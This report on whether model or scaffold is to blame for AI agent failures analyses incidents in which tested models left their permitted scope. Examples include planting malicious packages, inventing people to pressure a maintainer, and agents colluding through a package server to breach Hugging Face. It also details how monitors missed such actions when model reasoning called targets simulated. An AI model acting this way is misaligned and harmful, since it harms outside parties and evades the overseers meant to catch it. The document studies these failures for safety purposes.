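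In replays of the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, Anthropic added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its intended test area stayed at about 45%. Adding evidence at an earlier, less harmful step also made no clear difference to its actions.

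A blunter correction worked better. After Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The July explanation is therefore partly right. Mythos 5 did respond to its target being real once the context left no room for doubt, but it needed far more convincing than the evidence called for.

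Anthropic replayed the moment when the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, and it never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name and other details with obviously fictitious ones. So the recognition mattered, but the outcome that had encouraged Anthropic in July was mostly luck.

How bad a 5.5% stopping rate is depends on what happens in later actions, which Anthropic does not know. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of such runs would end within 120 actions. If a model that carries on once will carry on again, many runs might never stop.

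Anthropic also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped when that opening stated that the situation was real and never stopped when it stated that the situation was a simulation. This shows that the model's action depended heavily on its conclusion about whether the situation was real. The result does not suggest a fix, because builders cannot rely on the model starting from the right conclusion.

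### Replays that changed the instructions

The test prompt had left out some things an ordinary employer would say. Anthropic tried adding three of them: what was in bounds, when the model could give up, and who had given permission.

The first addition was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when placed at the very end of the context, but the effect faded quickly as the model's own activity accumulated after the reminder.

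| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Although the wording was the same in both rows, someone who tested only the top row would conclude that the missing instruction caused the failure, while someone who tested only the fourth might say that the model ignores instructions. Anthropic calls this pattern a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The timing of the scaffold's instructions therefore matters as much as their wording, since rules stated only in the opening prompt may be hundreds of steps back when the model has to apply them.

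Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty, with a valid explanation, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. With this change, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time it was restarted from the point where its target went down. When it was restarted from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40% of replays.

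The incident with the early Opus 4.6 looks like the reverse of this experiment. That model tried to abort as soon as it saw that its target was unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run. The fault explains why the model was still running, but not why it entered a stranger's machine. When Anthropic later asked the model whether it was authorised to do that, it always said yes.

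With Opus 4.7, the issue was permission to access a real company's systems. Anthropic restarted the model near the point where it had discovered the company and measured how often it engaged with those systems at all, including just reading the company's pages.

| Change to the context | Replays that engaged the real company | Replays that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
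| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect of a model that already believed it was. Evidence that the target was real would have been the better fix for the internal research model, for which that question was decisive. No single missing sentence explains all the incidents, because different models needed different information.

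### Replays that changed the model

Anthropic also kept each transcript unchanged and let different models choose the next action. It tried nine models at three moments, each just before the original model did something harmful. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the model did not go ahead with the harmful action.

| Model choosing the next action | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
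|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 held back every time on Mythos 5's transcript, as only Sonnet 5 also did, but it was among the worst of the nine models on the internal research model's transcript. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two older models that did best on that transcript, held back about 85% of the time. So whether a better model would have avoided the failure has a different answer for each incident if the better model is Opus 5, but roughly the same answer for all three if it is Mythos 5.1.

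These figures somewhat favour the replacements. Anthropic chose moments at which the original models had already gone wrong, and nobody replayed moments at which Mythos 5.1 would have failed instead. Each replay also covered only one turn, and the replacement inherited another model's steps, which ranged from fewer than 70 on Mythos 5's transcript to about 1,800 on Opus 4.7's. A cautious first turn doesn't show that the model would still be cautious thirty hours later.

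### Safeguards that depend on the model

Anthropic tested whether the monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the incidents, and the results show an interaction between model and scaffold especially clearly. One monitor, which reads transcripts afterward and flags dangerous conduct, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning described everything as simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

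The same change had the opposite effect with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident because the model's reasoning eventually described the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Tuning the monitor on either incident alone would have made it worse at catching the other.

A second safeguard, which checks each action in Claude Code before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the safeguard is instructed not to block. In tests, the classifiers that guard Anthropic's released models stopped all three runs before the models had taken any action, because the instructions described an attack. Anthropic therefore does not use these classifiers in such exercises.

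### Rebuilding the situation from scratch

To see the behaviour develop from the start, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the environment. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82%. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

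Anthropic advises caution with the absolute numbers, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often an impossible task with vague limits turns up in ordinary use. Whenever a model did serious harm in these tests, it reasoned that the people or systems involved were fake, which they were. A model that is reckless only in simulations would therefore get the same score as one that also convinces itself that real situations are simulated. The real incidents are better evidence on that point because the belief was false in those cases.

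The ranking of models also depends on the scenario. In coding tasks that models could not finish without testing the limits of their sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross those limits in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. In a simplified copy of the attack in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, none of eight production models carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

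That last result is evidence that training can create the tendency, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause for it in Mythos 5. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes and did not become more common as training continued. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and regrets its choice of which to release. One version had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, partly because staff found it more usable and partly because it suspected that these exercises made the model lazy.

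In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such exercises. The copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment used only 12 scenarios, but the two models shared the same early training, so this is a cleaner comparison than replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.

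### Two true counterfactuals

Anthropic still held in September that the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. There is little reason to doubt this, since even a reckless model cannot reach a stranger's database from a closed network. A more careful model would probably have avoided at least some of the harm even with internet access. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from single-turn replays and simulations. It is better for Mythos 5's incident than for the internal research model's.

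The two diagnoses therefore rest on different reference configurations. In July, Anthropic compared the incidents with how the same models would behave on the isolated network that everyone had intended. In September, it compared them with how a better-behaved model would act on the same open network. Similarly, the refund shop's two engineers each correctly measured the effect of a different swap.

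Anthropic decided the matter by a standard it stated near the start of the September assessment: "Ultimately, Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Accepting this standard makes the open network the situation in which to judge the model, much as accepting a norm singles out one condition as abnormal. Anthropic still counted the configuration error as the "proximate cause", but no longer treated it as an excuse for the model.

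The standard was not entirely new. In July, Anthropic had said that it most wanted to see a model recognise a real target and stop without prompting. It thought then that its newest model had done so and that the others had mostly been misled. The replays undermined much of that assessment. They showed that the stop was unlikely to recur and that Mythos 5's actions barely depended on the evidence it saw.

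The evidence could show whether a model would have acted differently with better information, but not how careful a model should be when its operator has told it something false. A reader who holds the tester fully responsible for the effects of a false prompt could accept the results of every replay and still keep the July verdict. That reader would have more trouble defending the verdict for Opus 4.7, which had recognized that the company was real.

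"Appropriately" is also vague. A narrower rule, such as "stop and ask before acting on any system the task does not name", would be easier to check against a transcript.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a second case, in which agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in the earlier incidents, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access.

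AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of them, AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 behaved in a similar way without a misconfigured network, so this kind of failure does not require a false statement about internet access. The set-up still mattered. AISI lists open internet access, monitoring not designed for the purpose, and the lack of any instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, but it misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

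The figure of 17 out of 19 overstates how decisive the model was, because many of those actions belong to one long run. Runs are a fairer unit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35. The other five models had none, but they had only about nine runs each, 44 in total. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would take no unsanctioned actions in nine runs about 12% of the time.

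The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI's data are also limited because it ran several models under one permissive set of conditions. The data could reveal differences between models but not the effect of the conditions. The same limit misled the farmer who gave yellow corn to every strain of fowl. Restricting internet access might have prevented all 19 actions, but the 122 runs could not have shown this.

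AISI and Anthropic both at first pointed at least partly to the set-up. AISI wrote that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged failures in security controls and model behaviour.

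### AISI's replays

In October, AISI published its own replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The replays started from the scaffold's summary of the worst run, written just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. AISI added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results.

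With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

Anthropic's single blunt line had stopped the original attack entirely. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic's line came in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still contained the attack plan, so the model was partly resolving a contradiction. Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about scope would normally come in the system or user prompt, but they still find the three exceptions concerning.

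The summary shows how hard it can be to separate the model from the scaffold. The original version called the maintainer a "persona", as though the person were a character in the exercise. This wording came from the model's mistaken reasoning, and the scaffold's summarising step then passed it on as background for everything that followed. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in all their replays, so their results do not measure how much the wording contributed.

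Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

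Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5's most common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

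### One model, two very different rates

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Four of those models also appear in Anthropic's simulation.

| Model | Anthropic's test: any severely harmful action | AISI's test: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
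| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both tests used a version of the same auditing program and ranked Mythos 5 far above the other models. Their results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 30 or more. Anthropic counted a broader range of actions and deliberately tried to provoke them, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of context in AISI's test before it could go further. Anyone reporting how dangerous Opus 5 is in such exercises would have to name the test along with the number.

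Practical obstacles in the environment also affected the rates, though less obviously. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited such obstacles in their reasoning, whereas Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore be due in large part to the obstacles in AISI's exercises, and it could score higher against an easier target.

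It is also unclear why the newer Claude models did so much better. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested. The later models did so much more often, and a model that suspects such a test may behave well for that reason. Anthropic had argued in September that better training environments probably explained the improvement. AISI's researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to training rather than awareness of the test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the two October analyses.

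METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may help settle some of this. It has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR assessment of Anthropic's August risk report, based on that report alone.

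According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest exercises until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs the tests. It did so because it holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This rule is compatible with Anthropic's standard that its models must behave well even when the environment fails. Anthropic's own incidents violated both.

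## Comparing repairs instead of naming a cause

AISI could tighten internet access and add live monitoring without first deciding whether Mythos 5 or the open network was to blame for the attacks in its exercises. A team with a failing agent can often do the same by asking which change would prevent the failure, what it would cost, and whether it would still work after the team replaces another part of the agent. Further testing can answer these questions even when the failure depended on both the model and the scaffold.

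### Causes as things to change

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, and Ross's *Causal Control* states a version of his criterion for diseases. A factor has causal control over an outcome if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed only that factor would change the outcome or its probability. The intervention doesn't have to be feasible. Doctors cannot replace the gene variant behind Huntington's, but it still causes the disease. Likewise, a shop that cannot retrain its supplier's model can still correctly call the model a cause.

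Many factors pass this test, so Ross also asks what kind of control each one gives. Lack of sleep makes people more likely to catch seasonal flu, yet doctors name the virus as the cause. Targeting the virus works against most cases of that flu, is likely to prevent each one, and works for people with different genes and surroundings. Ross calls this kind of control specific, probable and stable, and argues that medicine singles out the causes that offer it.

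The refund agent is more like phenylketonuria (PKU), a disorder that impairs nervous system development. PKU requires both a gene variant and a substance in the diet. Doctors cite both because each matters only when the other is present, and managing both is the most reliable way to control the disease. They can still prefer to target the diet, since they can change it but not the gene.

Stability is harder to judge for the refund agent, because the effect of each repair depends heavily on the other component. The failure rate left after each repair varies less. With approval it is 1% or 2%, depending on the model, and with the cautious model it is 1% or 3%, depending on the scaffold. A shop that wants to limit its losses needs to know the remaining failure rate more than the size of the improvement.

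Philosophers also use "specific" in two other ways, which favour different components here. In one sense, a specific cause gives fine control, as a volume dial does. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses this idea to separate causes that shape an outcome from those that only permit it, such as a protein that triggers the growth of a whole body part. The missing approval step permits wrong refunds, while the model largely determines who gets one and how much. So the model better explains why a customer received $80 rather than $20.

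In the other sense, a specific cause affects few other things. Adding approval changes only what happens to refund requests, while replacing the model can change every reply the agent writes. This second sense usually matters more when choosing a repair, because side effects are a drawback.

Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses the proposal that when people name "the" cause, they are saying which factor would be best to intervene on. Under this proposal, "the missing approval step caused the refunds" is a recommendation to add one. The recommendation depends on the shop's goal, but once the goal is fixed, it can be right or wrong. Woodward finds that the proposal fits many of the experiments on causal judgment but not all. He also warns that people sometimes single out the wrong factor for their goal. For example, they tend to pick the rarer of two joint causes, which may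 be hard to change. It is therefore safer to ask directly which factor to intervene on than to infer it from the cause someone names.

Comparing repairs still involves values. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, objects that people's judgments of stability are tied to how they value the background conditions. A manager who thinks shops should never pay without approval may ignore how a repair performs in shops that do. Ross quotes Woodward as accepting that people leave out circumstances that seem far-fetched or unimportant for the subject. An investigator can at least list the configurations the comparison covers, so readers who care about a different one can see that it is missing.

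### Three repairs for the refund agent

Suppose the shop tests all four configurations on the same 1,000 complaints, and 500 of those customers are owed a refund. The eager model requests all 500 of these refunds and another 400 that the shop doesn't owe. The cautious model requests 460 that the shop owes and 30 that it doesn't. When staff have to approve requests, they accept all the valid ones, plus 20 of the eager model's invalid ones or 10 of the cautious model's. These numbers are invented to match the failure rates above.

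| Repair | Wrong refunds | If the shop later switches models | If the shop later adds or drops approval | Valid refunds missed | Requests staff check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the model | 30 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Require approval | 20 | 10 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| Do both | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 490 |

Either repair alone still works if the other component changes, but undoing it brings back all 400 wrong refunds. With both repairs in place, undoing either one leaves at most 30. The shop should therefore consider which repair is more likely to be undone. A supplier may retire the cautious model, and the shop can't prevent that. The shop controls the approval step, but a busy manager may switch it off.

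The table covers only two models. A third model might write requests so persuasive that staff would approve many more invalid ones. A shop that expects to replace its model every year should test the approval step with several models, including some it doesn't plan to use.

The best repair also depends on the costs of errors and staff checks. Suppose each wrong refund costs the shop $50 and each missed valid refund costs $30 in lost business. If a staff check costs $1, requiring approval is cheapest at $1,900 per 1,000 complaints, compared with $2,190 for doing both and $2,700 for changing the model. If a check costs $3, changing the model is cheapest at $2,700, compared with $3,170 for doing both and $3,700 for requiring approval. Doing both is cheapest only when a check costs between about $1.71 and $2.04. All three repairs cost far less than the $20,000 the shop would lose to the 400 wrong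 refunds without a repair.

Two engineers who recommend different repairs may therefore both be right for their own companies, even if they use the same agent with the same failure rates and differ only in what they pay their staff.

The last row of the table is especially useful for the shop whose model ignores an outdated refund policy, because only the two repairs together would produce a large improvement.

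### Where developers put repairs

In the bug reports that Chen and colleagues collected from four agent projects, where developers made repairs depended on what the model did. When the model put unexpected values into a tool call, developers merged a scaffold fix in 22 reports and said the model should be improved in 5. When the model ignored an instruction, they merged a scaffold fix in 11 reports and said the model should be improved in 22.

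A likely reason is that code can check a tool call more easily than it can check whether the model followed the user's instructions. One fix in Gemini-CLI rejects file-read requests that lack a file path, and a fix in LangChain removes a stray label that the model puts in front of a database query. A reply that ignores the user's wishes can be perfectly well formed, so such a check may find nothing wrong with it. These figures show where developers found repairs practical, but they are weak evidence of how much the model or the scaffold contributed to the failures.

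Two proposed repairs can address different parts of the same failure. A Codex agent told its user that it was continuing to work and would return with results, but its turn had already ended. A user suggested that the program send a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training. The notification would not have prevented the false promise, but the user would have known to stop waiting. Better training might prevent the promise but would not help when a run stops for some other reason.

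The counts also depend on how the researchers labelled the reports. They gave each report only one label for the developers' position, and a merged scaffold fix took priority over anything the developers wrote about the model. A bug that developers patched in the scaffold and also hoped to remove through training would therefore count only as a scaffold repair. The researchers had a label for users who blamed both components, which they applied to five reports, but no equivalent label for developers.

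### Tools that diagnose and repair

Some researchers name a failure after one component and repair it in the other. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts failures by the capability the model lacks, such as using tools correctly, knowing facts that a task takes for granted, or finding information in a long run. It then matches these gaps with changes to the scaffold's context, tools or loop. For example, if a model loses track of an order number in a long conversation, a builder can repeat the number near the end of the context. The name and the repair don't conflict, because the name describes what the model lacks and the repair compensates for it in the scaffold.

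Other tools try to find the repair automatically. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* describes one called HarnessFix. It breaks a failed run into steps, links each step to the scaffold files that shaped it, and looks for the steps that caused the failure. It then combines similar diagnoses from several runs, because a single failure may be an accident. It writes a patch and keeps it only if the patch reduces the failure on separate tasks without breaking too many tasks that used to work.

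In one HarnessFix example, an agent had to request a payment through an app. The app's documentation listed the recipient's email address as required, but the model left it out. The scaffold hid the error, recorded the step as a success, and let the agent declare the task complete. HarnessFix assigned the failure to three layers of the scaffold: loop control, result checking, and logging. Its proposed repair shows the agent any errors and requires evidence of a real payment request before the task can end.

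This repair seems sensible. HarnessFix also detected the missing address, but it can attribute failures only to the scaffold's seven layers and can repair only the scaffold. Another model might have included the address and finished the task with the old scaffold.

With GPT-5 mini, the repairs raised the success rate by 18.4 percentage points on the research questions of GAIA, 12.0 on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, 8.9 on command-line tasks and 6.3 on tasks that use apps. Some of the test sets are small. The 8.9-point gain on command-line tasks amounts to about three more tasks out of 34, averaged over three runs.

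Chen and colleagues also tested whether the repairs carry over to other models. They took the GAIA scaffold that HarnessFix had repaired using GPT-5 mini and ran it, almost unchanged, with four others. The table compares the resulting gains with those from repairing the scaffold separately for each model.

| Model | Gain with the scaffold repaired for GPT-5 mini | Gain with the scaffold repaired for this model |
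|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9 | 14.5 |

All four models improved, so the repaired scaffold helped with problems that they shared. Several of the GAIA flaws, such as unsupported document formats, could stop any model. But the average gain was about 8 points, half the 16 points gained when the scaffold was repaired for each model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on matching the scaffold to the model, though luck in which patches HarnessFix found may explain part of the difference. The test covered only GAIA, so the transfer may not work equally well on the other three benchmarks.

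Diagnosing where a run went wrong still helps a repair tool look in the right place. When Chen and colleagues replaced the detailed diagnosis with plain summaries of the failed runs, the success rate on GAIA fell from 61.7% to 51.1%. Three annotators labelled 20 failed runs from each benchmark, and HarnessFix identified the same responsible step as they did in 85% of cases. However, the annotators' labels also described scaffold repairs, so this agreement can't show whether changing the model would have been a better repair.

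### Choosing one cause from a list

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, describe a system that improves a scaffold and trains a model in turn. A language model acts as a judge. It reads each failed run along with the scaffold's settings, and it has to choose one root cause from six:

- an ambiguous prompt
- a faulty tool definition
- a missing skill
- a fault in the program that runs the loop
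- a memory problem
- an error by the agent

The first five lead to a proposed scaffold repair. The judge chooses the sixth when it still attributes the failure to the model after inspecting the scaffold, and the system then proposes no scaffold repair.

Two experts labeled 200 failed runs using the same six labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had 90 minutes, or 27 seconds per run, and their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can apparently apply these labels quickly and fairly consistently, but two experts can agree on a label even when repairing another component would have worked just as well.

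The system's overall gains don't help separate the effects of the model and the scaffold either. Average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 58.5% to 78.9% over two rounds, but each round both changed the scaffold and trained the model.

A wrong label from a forced choice of this kind does little harm beyond wasting time when somebody tests the resulting repair. In one long run of Co-Harness, the first version of the scaffold crashed after 32 seconds because of a wrong memory setting. The judge classified this as faulty tool definitions, which describes the problem poorly, but the patch corrected the setting and the work continued. The system also keeps a patch only if it reduces the targeted failures without lowering results on other tasks. Later in the same run, it tried prompts written for particular kinds of problem, but they conflicted with the way the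 model Qwen3 reasons, and the system withdrew them.

A single label is also harmless when one component is clearly at fault, as with the parser that cuts off file names at the first space.

The label can mislead when it determines which repairs anyone considers. A judge reading the log of a wrong refund could reasonably blame either the program that runs the loop, for paying without approval, or the agent, for not checking the order. If the judge blamed the agent every time, Co-Harness would never propose an approval step, even though it would cut the failure rate from 40% to 2%. HarnessFix, by contrast, would never recommend a different model, even to the shop where each staff check costs $3 and changing the model is the cheapest repair.

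Counting the labels can also mislead people. HarnessFix labels every failure it diagnoses as a scaffold failure, so a manager who counted its labels to compare suppliers would conclude that the model was never at fault, even if the model were much worse.

People may also keep using a label after the configuration has changed. Suppose the shop files its wrong refunds under "scaffold fault", starts requiring approval for refunds, and closes the case. A year later, a manager drops approval for refunds under $20, believing that the model was never the problem, and wrong refunds under $20 start again. The manager would have known of the risk if the record had included the eager model's failure rate without approval.

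Chen, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate when a diagnosis requires working out how the run would have gone under different control flow. Failures that occur only when two conditions hold together often require that reasoning, so the judge is probably least reliable on these failures, where the choice of a single label matters most.

### A short form of report

An investigator can report the comparison of repairs in a few lines. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a failed run may reflect a real defect, chance, the environment, or an interaction among these. It recommends setting standards for an agent based on its results over many runs. The form below describes failures in the same way, by results over many runs. It resembles the lists of contributing factors in accident reports, with the measured effect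 of each change tried. The entries describe the fictional shop, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Eager model (March version) in scaffold 2.4, without approval, connected to a test copy of the payment system; 1,000 complaints, with a refund owed in 500 |
| Failure rate | Wrong refunds in 40% of runs (37% to 43%) |
| Interventions tried | Cautious model: 3% (2.1% to 4.3%), with 40 valid refunds missed. Approval: 2% (1.3% to 3.1%), with 900 staff checks. Both: 1% (0.5% to 1.8%), with 40 valid refunds missed and 490 staff checks |
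| Range across scaffolds | Eager model: 2% to 40% in two scaffolds. Cautious model: 1% to 3% in the same two |
| Not tried | Any third model; approval only for large refunds; a prompt telling the model to check each order; customers who try to deceive the agent |
| Standard behind any word of fault | The shop's manual requires staff to approve every refund, so the missing approval step is a fault by that standard. The shop has no written standard for the model |

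The configuration entry needs exact versions, which few published experiments with coding agents provide. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the results apply to the agent the shop runs today.

The intervals for the cautious model and for approval overlap, so 1,000 runs of each don't reliably show which repair leaves fewer wrong refunds. The shop has to choose between them on cost and on how likely each is to last.

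The range across scaffolds makes the report useful to other shops. Woodward observes that the strength of a poison does not depend on how often people swallow it, and likewise the effect of approval on the eager model does not depend on how many shops use that model. Separate rates for each configuration let a reader look up the nearest match, whereas an average would depend on the mix of shops tested.

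The last entry can stay empty if the shop had no rule about approval. The investigator could still report that adding approval cuts wrong refunds from 40% to 2%, without calling the lack of approval a fault. If the model's developer had published a rule for the model, the investigator should list that too. This would not change the measurements in the other entries.

When a complaint is about one refund, the investigator can add a line about that run, such as the share of replays in which the refund still went out after a change of model or a simulated refusal by staff.

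A small shop can use the form without thousands of runs. With 100 runs of each configuration, 40 wrong refunds would give an interval of about 31% to 50%, and 2 wrong refunds after adding approval would give about 0.6% to 7%. Those runs would be enough to show that approval reduces wrong refunds, but far too few to compare approval with the cautious model.

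## Accident investigation without a root cause, and who answers for the harm

Investigators of train crashes and hospital deaths also list contributing factors, often without naming a main cause. Safety researchers began to abandon the search for a single root cause decades ago, and some now apply their methods to AI agents. A serious objection is that a company whose agent has done harm may welcome a finding of many causes because it makes the company seem less responsible.

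### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account in *Human Error* (1990) and later papers. An organisation protects itself with layers of defence, such as procedures, alarms and trained staff. Every layer has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason separated active failures, the mistakes of people operating the system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier. Dropping approval at the refund shop creates a latent condition. With the cautious model, wrong refunds rise only from 1% to 3%, so the danger may go unnoticed until somebody installs the eager model.

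Reason argued that people will always make mistakes, so organisations should mainly change the conditions in which people work. His argument is less persuasive for agents, because a developer can retrain a model. But a shop that buys its model from a supplier is in much the same position as the organisations Reason described.

Richard Cook, a physician, drew a stronger conclusion in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He wrote that systems such as hospitals always contain faults and keep working because defences and alert staff make up for them. A catastrophe requires several faults together, each necessary but none sufficient alone, so he called attributing it to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He also warned that hindsight makes the danger seem more obvious than it was beforehand.

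Cook was describing failures in well-defended systems, which happen only when several faults combine. That description fits OpenAI's July 2026 incident much better than the parser and refund examples. It doesn't fit the parser that cuts every file name at the first space, because one fault is enough to cause that failure. It also doesn't fit the shop whose model ignores an outdated refund policy, because neither fault is necessary for the failure.

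### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left one another messages on that server and tricked it into sending requests to the internet for them. They then used login credentials that other people had exposed online, along with previously unknown software flaws, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*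 (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. The agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

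Several conditions had to occur together. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. Some agents also had budgets large enough to run for days.

The agents were also wrong about the scoring. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but the published benchmark paper led them to expect that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

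### A STAMP analysis of the attack

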